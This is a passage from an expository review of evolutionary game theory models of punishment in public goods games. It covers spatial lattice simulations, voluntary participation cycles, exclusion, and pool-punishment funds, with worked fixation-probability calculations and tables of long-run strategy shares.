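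The alliance needs a certain proportion of punishing defectors, and high fines prevent them from reaching it because they also fine each other. With a full cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors disappeared at moderate fines but came back when the full fine exceeded about 2.2. Above about 3.9, the punishing defectors died out and cooperation fell to its level without punishment. When contributors do the punishing, a higher fine never reduces cooperation. The advice in the title, *Punish, but not too hard*, therefore applies only when defectors do the punishing.

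With all four strategies present, punishing defectors usually died out quickly and didn't affect the outcome. Helbing and colleagues found an exception when the cost of punishing was very low and fines were moderate. At r = 3.5, with a full fine of 0.12 and a full cost of 0.005, defectors first drove out the non-punishing cooperators. Punishers and punishing defectors then together drove out the ordinary defectors, and after 12,000 rounds only those two types were left.

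Mayuko Nakamaru and Yoh Iwasa had studied the punishment of defectors on a lattice earlier, in 2005 and 2006, using the term "selfish punishers". They compared two rules for how strategies spread. Under the first, players with low payoffs are more likely to die, and under the second, players with high payoffs have more offspring. The first rule gives punishers a further benefit, because a neighbour they harm may die and leave a site for their offspring. Biologists call harming others at a cost to oneself spite, and it can succeed if the victims are competitors.

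Nakamaru reports in *The coevolution of altruism and punishment* that selfish punishers helped cooperation evolve in a well-mixed population under the survival rule but not under the fertility rule. On a lattice, they helped punishing cooperators spread under both rules, while non-punishing cooperators hindered their spread. Selfish punishers helped cooperation more in these models than in most of Helbing and colleagues' simulations. The lattice may also have helped because parents in this kind of model live on beside their offspring, and such overlap can favour helping even without punishment.

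### Whom to fine, and how much

More recently, researchers have used models to test whether punishers could do better by choosing their targets. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) placed two kinds of punisher on the lattice. Ordinary punishers always imposed the same fine. The others decided separately in each of their five groups whether to double both the fine and its cost. In one version of the model they doubled both when at least half the group contributed, and in the other when fewer than half did.

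With r = 2.5 and γ = 0.4, defectors lost their dominance at a basic fine of about 0.46 if punishers were harsher in cooperative groups, and at about 0.54 if they were harsher in uncooperative ones. In the first version, these punishers gave up little payoff deep in defectors' territory and more along the edges of their own clusters, where a defector was more likely to switch strategy. In the second, they gave up the most payoff where they were outnumbered, and they almost disappeared, leaving the ordinary punishers to remove the defectors.

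This 15% difference is between two ways of escalating, although Lee and colleagues present it as a saving over uniform punishment. The second threshold may be close to what ordinary punishers need by themselves, since they did nearly all the punishing there, but it is only an indirect estimate. The basic fine also understates how severe the first version is, because at 0.46 each escalating punisher fines a defector in a cooperative group 0.92. The simulations give good reason to concentrate punishment at the edges of clusters, but a lower basic fine does not show that a population spends less on punishment overall.

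Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, studied punishment beyond a player's immediate neighbours. Each player had eight neighbours and played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person version of the free-rider problem, with each of them. Two cooperators earned 1 each, two defectors earned nothing, and a defector who met a cooperator earned up to 1.2 while the cooperator lost 0.2. Direct punishers fined defectors among their own eight neighbours. Indirect punishers fined defectors among the sixteen players one step further away, who could harm the punishers' neighbours but had not harmed the punishers themselves.

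With a fine of 0.2, indirect punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment when imposing a fine cost less than 0.04. Defectors surrounded by punishers then paid more fines, and the punishers could bear the cost of fining more targets. At higher costs, fining the extra targets became a burden on the punishers. Cooperation disappeared at a cost above 0.1 with indirect punishment and above 0.15 with direct punishment.

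Raising the fine could also make indirect punishment less effective. At a punishment cost of 0.03, a fine of only 0.1 established cooperation, but at higher fines non-punishing cooperators replaced the punishers and cooperation broke down. It returned only when the fine exceeded 0.58. Eliminating defectors took a fine of 0.66, compared with 0.26 for direct punishment. This is probably because a fine imposed from two steps away protects anyone in between, including people who don't punish, so punishers lose some of the benefit of separating into their own clusters.

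In *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) model "egoistic" punishers, who pay to take back what defectors gained from the punishers' contributions. These punishers displace those who get nothing back. The model makes the second-order problem easier by assumption, because punishing brings in income.

A related idea, that people should punish members of another category but not their own, has so far been tested only in a well-mixed population. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided players into two classes and let contributors fine only the defectors of the other class. Players from both classes could still meet in the same groups of five. They conclude that when fines are light and r is low, this arrangement supports cooperation better than fining all defectors.

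Their equations are less favourable to punishing only the other class when the population is large and the two classes are equal in size. Each punisher then has half as many targets and each defector half as many punishers, which has the same effect as halving both β and γ. The cost of contributing stays the same, so a larger share of players must contribute for cooperation to take hold. With r = 2.5, a fine of 0.5 and a punishment cost of 0.2, that share is 64% if players punish only the other class and 46% if they punish defectors in both.

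In finite populations, Feng and colleagues found more cooperation with two classes when the fine was small relative to its cost, and less when it was large. Total earnings were always higher with two classes, possibly because players spent less on punishing each other. Cooperation collapsed when one class punished less effectively than the other, but they created this imbalance by reducing one class's fines, which also weakened punishment overall. Every contributor in the model punishes, so it has no second-order free-riders and cannot show whether dividing the population into classes would help against them.

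### Rules, networks and starting points

The advantage of punishers over non-punishing cooperators does not depend on the exact shape of the grid. Helbing and colleagues obtained similar results after rewiring 99% of the links at random while leaving each player with four neighbours. The advantage seems to depend on players repeatedly meeting the same few others. Punishers also displaced non-punishing cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25. As groups approach the size of the population, everyone meets everyone else, and Helbing and colleagues expect defectors to win as they do in a well-mixed population.

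The effect of punishment is less predictable on networks where some people have far more contacts than others. In *Punishment Leads to Cooperative Behavior in Structured Societies*, cooperation evolved only when players had both a social structure and the option to punish, and the results depended on how unevenly links were distributed. Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues (2013), in *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs*, studied two-person games on networks with features of real social ones and found that the effect of punishment depended strongly on its relative cost. Helbing and colleagues conjectured, from models without punishment, that uneven networks would reduce free-riding further.

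Lee and colleagues varied K in the copying rule between 0.05 and 0.5, which moved the thresholds but did not change which version of escalation worked better. How the rule treats equal earners matters more for second-order free-riders, who cooperate but do not punish. If players copy only those who earn more, as in the 2003 model, these free-riders can survive indefinitely once the defectors are gone. If equal earners sometimes copy each other, drift continues until either the free-riders or the punishers disappear. Real people may follow neither rule, and experiments with human players on networks test this directly.

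The most serious limitation is that the final shares can depend on the starting arrangement, although Helbing and colleagues state that they do not on a large enough lattice. When Lee and colleagues began with square blocks of 400 players, each block with a single strategy, instead of a random mixture, the final shares differed even after 100,000 rounds on a lattice of 1.44 million players. The threshold of 0.54 fell to about 0.51. Adding very rare exploration to a random start did not change the thresholds, so Lee and colleagues regard the random start as the more reliable guide.

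Neither kind of start tests whether rare punishers can invade. The runs with three strategies began with a third of the players as punishers and another third as cooperators. About one in every 38 three-by-three blocks then contains no defector, so a lattice of 160,000 players begins with thousands of possible islands. The table above suggests that at r = 3.8 a block of this size is about the smallest that can be expected to grow. If 1% of the players were punishers and the rest defectors, the chance that a given block consisted entirely of punishers would be one in 10¹⁸. Smaller clusters sometimes grow by luck, but at r = 3.8 a lone punisher has less than one chance in a thousand of being copied each time a neighbouring defector compares payoffs with it.

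Gradual evolution may remove the need for a large cluster of committed punishers to appear at once. In *Runaway selection for cooperation and strict-and-severe punishment* (2009), Nakamaru and Ulf Dieckmann let the amounts that players contribute and punish vary continuously. On a lattice, defectors who never punished gradually evolved into cooperators who punished severely, provided that neither contributing nor punishing reduced a player's payoff too much. Each generation needed to be only slightly more cooperative or more punitive than the last. This helps explain the origin of punishment if norms can develop gradually, but the simulations with fixed strategies still leave it unexplained.

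## Voluntary participation and the rise of punishers

On a lattice, punishers need to form a cluster before they can spread against defectors. Clusters cannot form in a well-mixed population, but punishers could still begin to spread there if the defectors disappeared first. Defectors can disappear when participation is voluntary, because defectors with nobody to exploit do worse than people who opt out.

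### The cycle of cooperation, defection and abstention

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, studied a public goods game that has no punishment but lets players opt out. From time to time, N players drawn at random are invited to play. Those who decline earn a fixed income σ, as does a player who is the only one to accept. Otherwise, those who accept form a group of S players and share the pot. The income σ is higher than the 0 that each player earns in a group of defectors, but lower than the (r − 1)c that each earns in a group of contributors.

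When most players contribute, defectors earn the most. When most players defect, the game yields almost nothing, so players who stay out earn more. When most players stay out, contributing becomes worthwhile again and the cycle restarts.

The last step depends on group size. With r = 3 and c = 1, a contribution returns 3/S to the contributor, which is 1.5 in a group of two, 1 in a group of three and 0.6 in a group of five. Contributing is therefore profitable in a pair, whatever the partner does. If N = 5, contributors earn more than defectors on average whenever more than about 46% of the population stays out.

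Within any one group, a defector earns one unit more than a contributor, but cooperators can still earn more on average across groups. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten, where r = 5. One group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn 0, and eight defectors, who earn 1. Cooperators average 2.4 across the two groups and defectors only 1.6, because most cooperators are in the richer group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises easily in small groups, where a player's own contribution makes up much of the pot.

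The advantage doesn't last, because as contributors multiply, more players accept invitations, groups grow and defecting again earns more than contributing. In a large well-mixed population with r above 2, the shares of the three strategies can cycle indefinitely. With r = 3 and σ = 1, an average of 46% of players stay out over time, while 27% contribute and 27% defect. Average income over time is exactly σ, which is what people would earn if the game didn't exist, but more than the zero they would earn under permanent defection.

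Voluntary participation helps cooperators more on a lattice. In simulations with groups of nine neighbours and σ = 1, cooperators survived in a compulsory game only if r was above about 3.9, but in a voluntary game they survived whenever r was above 2. When r was above about 4.17, non-participants died out and cooperators survived without them. At low values of r, however, average income fell below σ, so the population would have earned more if there had been no game to join.

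### Adding punishers

In *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, James Fowler (2005) added punishers to this cycle. They fine defectors and, more lightly, cooperators who do not punish. He concluded that a single punisher can invade a population of non-participants, and that only a population of punishers is stable. This requires that the fine exceed the cost of contributing and that universal contribution yield more than staying out.

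Fowler also argued that the freedom to leave limits Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise any custom. If people can leave, a custom survives only if it makes them better off than they would be alone. The argument holds only if nobody fines people for leaving.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), point out two faults in Fowler's model. First, a contributor can play the game alone, which in Fowler's example triples the contribution at no risk. Second, punishers fine cooperators for not punishing even when there are no defectors, although nobody could then tell a cooperator from a punisher.

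Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund had corrected both faults in 2006, and the result became less clear. Depending on its starting point, a large population either settles on a mixture of punishers and cooperators or keeps cycling through the three strategies other than punishment. Hauert and colleagues say that the equations for an infinite population are also structurally unstable, so slight changes to the model can alter the long-run outcome. They therefore turned to finite populations, where chance can move a population from one pattern to the other.

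### Jumps between uniform populations

Their main example has 100 players, groups of up to five, r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1, γ = 0.3 and β = 1. Apart from σ, these are the values used earlier to show why a lone punisher fails. A player's chance of being copied is proportional to 0.751 + 0.249 × payoff.

Their analysis, like the earlier figures for a population of 100, assumes that exploration is very rare. Everyone then follows the same strategy nearly all the time, and the population occasionally switches from one strategy to another. This reduces a model with four strategies to a handful of fixation probabilities, each involving only two strategies.

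| Population | Newcomer | Chance that the newcomer's strategy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 0.08 |
| Defectors | Non-participant | 0.25 |
| Non-participants | Cooperator | 0.07 |
| Non-participants | Punisher | 0.07 |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 0.01 |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 0.01 |

The other jumps are too unlikely to matter much. A non-participant among defectors is the most likely to spread, since it earns 1 while they earn 0. The 0.01 between cooperators and punishers is the chance expected when neither type has an advantage.

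The most important number is the 0.07 for a punisher among non-participants. At first this punisher has no partners and nobody to fine, so it earns 1 like everyone else. If a few others happen to copy it, they sometimes meet and earn 2 each, and from then on selection favours them.

In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Let P, C, O and D be the shares of time that it consists of punishers, cooperators, non-participants (who opt out) and defectors. Each newcomer is equally likely to have any of the three missing strategies, so that factor cancels and the balance equations are

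- defectors: 0.25D = 0.08C
- non-participants: 0.14O = 0.25D
- punishers: 0.01P = 0.07O + 0.01C
- cooperators: 0.09C = 0.07O + 0.01P

Setting O = 1 gives D = 0.56, C = 1.75 and P = 8.75, and these values also satisfy the fourth equation. Dividing each by their total of 12.06 gives 72.6% for punishers, 14.5% for cooperators, 8.3% for non-participants and 4.6% for defectors. The published shares are 72%, 14%, 9% and 5%. The small differences come from rounding the probabilities to two decimals.

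Punishers have a large share because their populations last longer. Non-participants give way to cooperators as often as to punishers, but a population of cooperators lasts for an average of only 33 newcomers before another strategy replaces it, while a population of punishers lasts for 300. When punishers do give way to cooperators and then to defectors, non-participants replace the defectors, and punishers can then replace the non-participants.

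The next table compares this game with three variants. The last column is the average income, calculated from the shares by counting 2 for each contributor, 1 for each non-participant and 0 for each defector.

| Game | Punishers | Cooperators | Non-participants | Defectors | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | – | 100% | 0 |
| Voluntary, without punishment | – | 39% | 48% | 13% | 1.26 |
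| Voluntary, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 1.81 |
| Voluntary, non-participants also fined | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% | 1.56 |

In the compulsory game, the population has no practical way to escape defection. Defectors had a share of only 72% in the earlier example of a compulsory game because selection was weaker, so rare punishers sometimes spread by luck. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* observes that non-participants are essential to cooperation in the voluntary game, even though their share is small.

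Voluntary participation therefore explains how rare punishers can displace defectors in a well-mixed population, which few other models do. Cooperators can still undermine the punishers, but voluntary participation brings the punishers back each time, and average income is well above what people would earn on their own.

In a population of 1,000, the same calculation gives punishers over 90%, because drift from punishers to cooperators becomes ten times less likely while punishers' chance among non-participants falls only to about a third. But the method applies to larger populations only if exploration is also rarer. Otherwise, the small advantage that occasional defectors give cooperators over punishers would outweigh drift.

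Hauert and colleagues ran simulations with an exploration rate of 0.001, at which about ten newcomers arrive during a typical takeover by drift, and punishers still dominated. They report that the method works for rates up to around 1/M. At higher rates, according to a summary on EvoLudo, cooperation can reach high levels even in compulsory games, so opting out is not the only way for punishers to get started.

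The results also depend on which strategies the model includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that the original four strategies include only one kind of punisher, who contributes and fines only defectors. With strong selection, cooperation was just as common when any participant could fine any other, which makes nine strategies. It collapsed with 24 strategies, when non-participants could also punish and be punished.

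### Fining people who stay out

Hauert and colleagues also considered stricter punishers, who fine cooperators for failing to punish defectors. This made little difference, because a cooperator reveals an unwillingness to punish only when a defector is in the group, and cooperators, defectors and punishers are seldom present together when exploration is rare.

Punishers do worse when they also fine non-participants. A lone punisher among non-participants pays 1.2 to fine the four others in its group and is left with −0.2, while most of the population earns 1. Its chance of taking over drops from 0.07 to 0.005, half the neutral value. With 0.005 in the balance equations, punishers make up the population 39% of the time, close to the published 40%.

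These fines make punishers harder to displace once they are common, although non-participants were never much of a threat to them. The fines mainly prevent the state in which punishers used to become established. They also remove Fowler's limit on harmful customs, since people who would be fined for leaving may be better off obeying a custom that does them no good.

### When opting out does not help

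Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd objected in 2009 that voluntary participation alone does not produce these results, which also depend on what non-participants earn and on whether one participant or a very small group can profit from the venture. Many real forms of cooperation fail one of these conditions.

Opting out differs from free-riding only when people who opt out don't share in the benefits. Raiders can divide captured cattle among themselves, but warriors who save a village also save those who refused to fight, so anyone who declines to join the defence is a free-rider. Hauert and colleagues accept this limit. They cite climate protection as a project that nobody can opt out of, and they expect widespread defection there.

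Opting out must also yield a higher payoff than belonging to a group of defectors. This is plausible if joining a hunt means neglecting one's garden for the day. But where hunters bring their kill back to camp and share it, a person can tend the garden and still get some meat.

Setting σ to 0 in the example removes the advantage of opting out. A non-participant among defectors then has only the neutral chance of taking over, one in 100 instead of one in four. Defectors hold the population about 57% of the time and punishers about 34%. If σ falls any lower, the population becomes trapped in defection. Too high an income from opting out can also draw punishers out of the game. As Shin and colleagues point out, the remaining defectors then face fewer fines and multiply.

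The payoff for people who turn up alone also matters. In the 2007 model they earn σ, the same as non-participants. If they earn nothing instead, contributors do better than non-participants only when contributors exceed about 16% of the population. In a population of 100, a lone punisher's chance of taking over then falls from 0.07 to about 0.0055, so non-participants predominate 54% of the time and punishers 37%. In a population of 1,000, about 160 contributors would have to accumulate by chance, which is practically impossible.

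Economies of scale cause a similar difficulty. Two people can gather food together but cannot hunt a whale or build a fort. If, in the example, groups with fewer than four contributors produce nothing and their members lose what they put in, contributors must make up about 71% of the population before joining gives a higher payoff than staying out. Non-participants still replace defectors, but they then remain because contributors are too rare to do better by joining.

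Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, offer a way round this problem, but only when selection is very weak. They let r vary with the number of contributors in a compulsory game and found that only its value in groups where everyone contributes affects the long-run shares of cooperators and defectors. With 100 players in groups of five and no punishment, cooperators are more common than defectors if that value exceeds about 5.2, no matter how little groups with fewer contributors produce. Under such weak selection, players copy each other almost at random, so the population can drift through the unprofitable stages, but it gets stuck when payoffs matter more.

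A later paper by three of the same researchers responded to a related criticism of the 2007 model, that small groups make cooperation too easy because contributors get so much of their contribution back. In the revised game, each contribution benefits only the other participants, so contributors recover none of what they put in, even in a pair. Punishers nevertheless dominated even more than before. Defectors displace ordinary cooperators faster in this version, so the population spends less time cooperating without punishment.

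This is a good answer to that criticism, but it doesn't deal with economies of scale. Two contributors still earn (r − 1)c each in the revised game, which is more than they would earn by staying out. The explanation works best for ventures that a few people can start, where they can withhold the proceeds from others and where joining a group of idlers wastes a person's time.

### Non-participants who help or harm the group

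All these models assume that people who stay out have no effect on those who play. In practice, patients who pay for private treatment may shorten the queue at a public hospital, and an expert who leaves a shared project may weaken it. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) let each non-participant add a fixed amount to the participants' pot or subtract it. They kept the same fines and analysed the game with the rare-exploration method, but with stronger selection.

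| r = 3 | Each non-participant takes 1 | No effect | Each non-participant adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | Punishers 13%, non-participants 85% | Punishers 86% | Punishers 88% |
| σ = 0.5 | Punishers prevail | Punishers 86% | Defectors 100% |

Harmful non-participants make it harder for contributors to get started. In a group of two contributors and three non-participants, the contributors produce 6 and lose 3 of it. After subtracting their own contribution, each is left with 0.5. If the payoff for staying out, σ, is 1, this is half of what they would earn by not participating. If σ = 0.5, they do equally well either way, and punishers can establish themselves.

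Helpful non-participants can do more damage, because defectors benefit from what they add. One non-participant among four defectors adds 1 to the pot, giving each defector 0.25. Two non-participants among three defectors give each defector 0.67, more than the 0.5 that non-participants earn at the lower income. The more people leave, the better the remaining defectors do, so non-participants no longer replace them and the cycle stops. By Song and colleagues' formula, the cycle continues only if non-participants earn at least about 0.6 times what each of them adds.

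When σ = 1, the cycle survives, and punishers need a synergy factor of at least 2 to hold the population at least half the time. Helpful non-participants lower this threshold to about 1.4, while harmful ones raise it to about 3. Harmful non-participants can also keep the cycle going when σ is negative, meaning that staying out carries a penalty, because they leave defectors even worse off. This seems to be exceptional, since punishers hardly ever established themselves at negative σ in 10,000 calculations with randomly chosen settings.

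### Exclusion as a sanction that pays

In all these games, people avoid defectors by leaving, but they could also make the defectors leave. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, replaced punishers with excluders in a compulsory game. Excluders contribute and then give up some of their payoff for each defector they shut out. An excluded defector gets nothing from the pot, so it is divided among fewer people.

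This can make up for the cost of the sanction. Again with r = 3 and c = 1, suppose a lone excluder among four defectors pays 0.3 to exclude each of them. The excluder contributes 1, pays 1.2 and keeps the whole pot of 3, for a net payoff of 0.8, while the defectors get 0. A lone punisher who spent the same amount on fines ended up with −1.6. If exclusion never fails, excluders can invade a population of defectors whenever excluding a defector costs less than (r − 1)c/(N − 1), which is 0.5 in the example.

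Part of this success comes from the assumption that a lone contributor can profit, which Hauert and colleagues criticised in Fowler's model. An excluder who has driven everyone else away still gets back three times their contribution. If the project needed at least two people, an excluder left alone would gain nothing from it and would lose what they spent on exclusion.

Exclusion also works better than fines against second-order free-riders. Excluders always remove the defectors from their own groups, while cooperators who do not exclude share with defectors whenever no excluder is present. In the example, excluders therefore earn more than cooperators on average until they make up about 21% of contributors, even though a cooperator earns at least as much as an excluder in the same group. Above that share, cooperators earn more because most groups already have an excluder.

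Defectors cannot return once excluders exceed about 4.5%. Occasional newcomers who defect therefore keep the excluders near 21%. With fines, these newcomers would slowly eliminate the punishers instead. Everyone contributes and earns 2.

Sasaki and Uchida obtained similar results when exclusion sometimes failed, provided that it reduced the excluder's payoff only slightly. But when the reduction was 0.28 per defector, unreliable exclusion let the population drift back to defection.

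Excluders can bear much higher costs on a lattice. *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (2017) reports that, at r = 3.8, excluders drove out defectors at costs of up to about 9.4 when ordinary cooperators were present. The limit was much lower without the cooperators.

Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared exclusion with voluntary participation in simulations where players knew each other's reputations. Cooperation lasted when a candidate needed every member's consent to join a group, but not when anyone who wished could join. In these simulations, the freedom to leave was not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. This does not contradict the 2007 result, because the model has no separate punishers.

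Exclusion is most useful when members can easily see who has contributed and can withhold the benefit from those who have not. If excluders also have to pay for monitoring, they earn less than cooperators even when nobody defects. Sasaki and Uchida conclude that cooperators then displace the excluders and universal cooperation is no longer stable. People who pay into a punishment fund face the same difficulty.

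## Paying into a punishment fund

People who pay into a punishment fund lose the money even when nobody defects, so they seem less able than peer punishers to hold out against cooperators who pay nothing. Yet the first experiment on punishment in public goods games, Yamagishi's 1986 study, used a fund. Anonymous players in Japan decided how much to pay into it before they decided how much to contribute to the public good. The size of the fund determined the fine for those who contributed least. Players cooperated more with this system than without it.

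Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 four-person groups of North Americans and obtained the same main results. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese had, and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. Yamagishi had also expected the two nationalities to differ in how much they paid towards sanctions, but they did not.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described similar arrangements outside the laboratory in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries. In several of her cases, the users paid to enforce their own rules. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010) point out in *Social Control and the Social Contract* that irrigators in Spain and the Philippines enforced their rules largely without help from the state, and that such systems can break down when authorities impose rules from above.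 These cases show that people can finance enforcement themselves, but not how the practice starts or why people keep paying.

Anger may explain why someone fines a free-rider afterwards, but it is unlikely to fully explain why people pay into a punishment fund, because they pay before anyone has free-ridden.

### The fee and the fine

The same four researchers built the standard model of punishment funds in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010). Participation is voluntary, and a contribution benefits only the other participants, as in the revised version of the 2007 model.

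A pool punisher contributes c to the public good and also pays a fee G into the fund. Each defector then pays a fine of B for every pool punisher in the group. In a group of N where k players contribute and V of these are pool punishers, the payoffs are

- cooperator: rc(k − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- pool punisher: rc(k − 1)/(N − 1) − c − G
- defector: rck/(N − 1) − BV

The main simulations use N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1 and G = B = 0.7. With these values, pool punishers in a group of five pool punishers earn 1.3 each. A lone defector among four pool punishers collects 3 and pays 2.8 in fines, so it earns 0.2, while the pool punishers earn 0.55 each. A lone pool punisher among four defectors loses 1.7, while the defectors still earn 0.05 each.

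Rare pool punishers therefore face the same problem as rare peer punishers. If everyone must play, pool punishers in a large population do better than defectors only when their share exceeds (c + G)/[(N − 1)B], about 61%. For peer punishers with γ = β = 0.7, the threshold is 68%.

The fund's lower threshold comes from the generous assumption that one fee buys a fine on every defector in the group, however many there are. A peer punisher pays for each fine separately, so fining four defectors costs 2.8, compared with 0.7 for a pool punisher. Sigmund and colleagues interpret the fine as an average, since twice as many inspections will catch a free-rider twice as often. That explains why fines grow with the number of people who pay into the fund, but a real fund would also have to spread its inspections across offenders when there were more of them.

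For pool punishment to get started, the income from staying out has to satisfy

0 < σ < (r − 1)c − G.

Staying out must again be better than joining a group of defectors, but it must now be worse than joining a group of pool punishers, who also pay the fee. In the example, σ must be below 1.3. For peer punishers, σ only has to be below (r − 1)c, which equals 2, because they pay nothing for punishment when nobody defects. If people could earn 1.5 on their own, peer punishment could spread among them but pool punishment could not.

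### Why a fund exposes those who do not pay

Stricter peer punishers made little difference in the voluntary game because peer punishers can tell who is unwilling to punish only when a defector is present.

Players decide before the game whether to pay into the fund, which reveals whether they support punishment. Someone who contributes to the public good but not to the fund is therefore just as easy to identify when the group has no defectors.

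If the fund fines only defectors, one cooperator in a group with four pool punishers earns 2 and the pool punishers earn 1.3 each, so cooperating without paying the fee is the better choice. If the fund also fines people for not paying, the cooperator owes 2.8 and ends up with −0.8.

This form of second-order punishment also seems to avoid the regress to ever higher orders of punishment. A single fee funds the fines on both defectors and cooperators, so in the model nobody can pay to fine defectors without also paying to fine cooperators.

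### Takeovers under strong imitation

Sigmund and colleagues calculated the long-run shares with the rare-exploration method described for voluntary participation. They also took the strength of selection, s, to its upper limit, so that players always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less.

This simplifies the fixation probabilities. A newcomer's strategy is certain to take over if it earns more than the residents' strategy at every stage of its spread. It cannot take over if it earns less at any stage, and it has the neutral probability of 1/M if the two always earn the same. Defectors therefore always replace cooperators, and non-participants always replace defectors.

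A single contributor among non-participants has no partner and earns the same as they do, so the next change is as likely to eliminate the new strategy as to produce a second contributor. Two contributors earn more than the non-participants, and under strong imitation their strategy is then certain to take over. The chance of a takeover from a single contributor is therefore one half. This applies to cooperators and peer punishers, and also to pool punishers if the condition on σ holds. Defectors cannot spread in this way because two defectors who meet earn nothing.

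As before, C, D, O and P are the long-run shares of cooperators, defectors, non-participants and punishers. With peer punishment, drift can replace punishers with cooperators or cooperators with punishers, each with probability 1/M. The balance equations are

- defectors: D = C
- non-participants: O = D
- punishers: P/M = O/2 + C/M

Setting C = 2 gives D = O = 2 and P = M + 2. Dividing each by their sum, M + 8, gives the shares: 2/(M + 8) each for C, D and O, and (M + 2)/(M + 8) for P. With M = 100 players, the population consists of peer punishers 94% of the time. Second-order fines don't change this result, because a takeover never involves more than two strategies at once.

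A fund that fines only defectors does much worse. The first cooperator to appear among pool punishers avoids the fee and is certain to take over, so the last equation becomes P = O/2. Pool punishers then hold the population only 1/7 of the time (14%), while cooperators, defectors and non-participants each hold it 2/7 of the time. Cooperators or pool punishers replace non-participants, but cooperators soon replace the pool punishers, and defectors then replace the cooperators.

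If the fund also fines cooperators who do not pay, no newcomer can displace pool punishers. Pool punishers still replace non-participants half the time, so they eventually take over permanently and the shares become (0, 0, 0, 1). Starting with defectors, this takes an average of only 15 newcomers. Sigmund and colleagues simulated all five strategies with second-order fines, also starting with defectors, and pool punishers again ended up with a very stable majority.

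When peer and pool punishers compete, the result again depends on second-order punishment. Let F be the share of pool punishers and P that of peer punishers. Without second-order fines, a peer punisher in a population of pool punishers has nobody to fine and pays no fee. Either a peer punisher or a cooperator can then displace them, and the equations become

- defectors: D = C
- non-participants: 3O/2 = D
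- pool punishers: 2F = O/2
- peer punishers: P/M = O/2 + F + C/M

These give C = D = 6, O = 4, F = 1 and P = 3M + 6, which sum to 3M + 23. With 100 players (M = 100), the population consists of peer punishers 95% of the time and pool punishers 0.3% of the time.

With second-order fines, pool punishers also fine peer punishers for not paying into the fund. A peer punisher among them saves 0.7 and loses 2.8, so pool punishers again take over permanently. Established authorities similarly forbid people to take the law into their own hands. The takeover can take a long time, because non-participants may give way to peer punishers first, and a population of 100 peer punishers lasts for an average of 400 newcomers. Pool punishers cannot invade that population directly, so they have to wait for it to collapse.

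In a compulsory game, a punishment fund fails just as peer punishment does. Pool punishers who also fine people for not paying into the fund would be stable if they were already common, but they cannot spread when rare.

### Efficiency and stability

The table gives the long-run shares with 100 players. The average income follows from the payoffs in each uniform population: 2 for cooperators and peer punishers, 1.3 for pool punishers, 1 for non-participants and 0 for defectors.

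| Voluntary game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | – | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Peer punishment | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.94 |
| Fund that fines only defectors | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 1.04 |
| Fund that also fines non-payers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.30 |
| Peer punishers against the first fund | 95%, nearly all peer | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1.95 |
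| Peer punishers against the second fund | 100%, all pool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.30 |

The stricter fund makes cooperation permanent, but it reduces average income by about a third compared with peer punishment. Occasional collapses in cooperation lower peer punishers' income by only about 0.06 on average, whereas pool punishers pay a fee of 0.7 in every game. The fund prevails despite the lower income because players compare themselves with others in the same population, and a peer punisher surrounded by pool punishers does badly.

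The loss depends mostly on the fee. *Social Control and the Social Contract* uses groups of eight and sets both the fee (G) and the fine (B) at 0.2, so a population of pool punishers earns 1.8. Small fines are enough there because a lone defector receives seven fines.

Stability also matters more when people often try new strategies. In Sigmund and colleagues' simulations with both kinds of punisher and no second-order fines, an exploration rate of around 0.01 was enough to destroy cooperation, and most players stayed out of the game. With second-order fines, pool punishers withstood much higher rates. A community with many newcomers therefore has a better reason to pay for a fund than a settled community does.

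### Conditions the model takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the fund fines people who do not pay into it. Sigmund and colleagues compare games with and without this rule, but their players cannot choose which one they play. They argue that a sanctioning institution will almost inevitably treat failure to support it as a serious offence. This is plausible for an established authority, but less so for neighbours setting up their first fund.

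Suppose players could instead pay the same fee into a more lenient fund, which fines only defectors, and supporters of the strict fund did not fine them for this. While everyone pays, supporters of either fund earn 1.3, so the lenient fund can replace the strict one by drift. Cooperators then replace the lenient fund's supporters. With 100 players and no peer punishers, the same kind of balance equations give the strict fund a share of 91% instead of 100%. If the strict fund's fee is even slightly higher than the lenient fund's, its share falls to 9%.

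The regress of punishment therefore returns if people can pay for one kind of fine without the other. Sigmund and colleagues say that second-order punishment may raise the cost of the fund without changing their results, as long as the condition on σ holds. This is correct for the strategies they include, because players cannot choose a cheaper fund.

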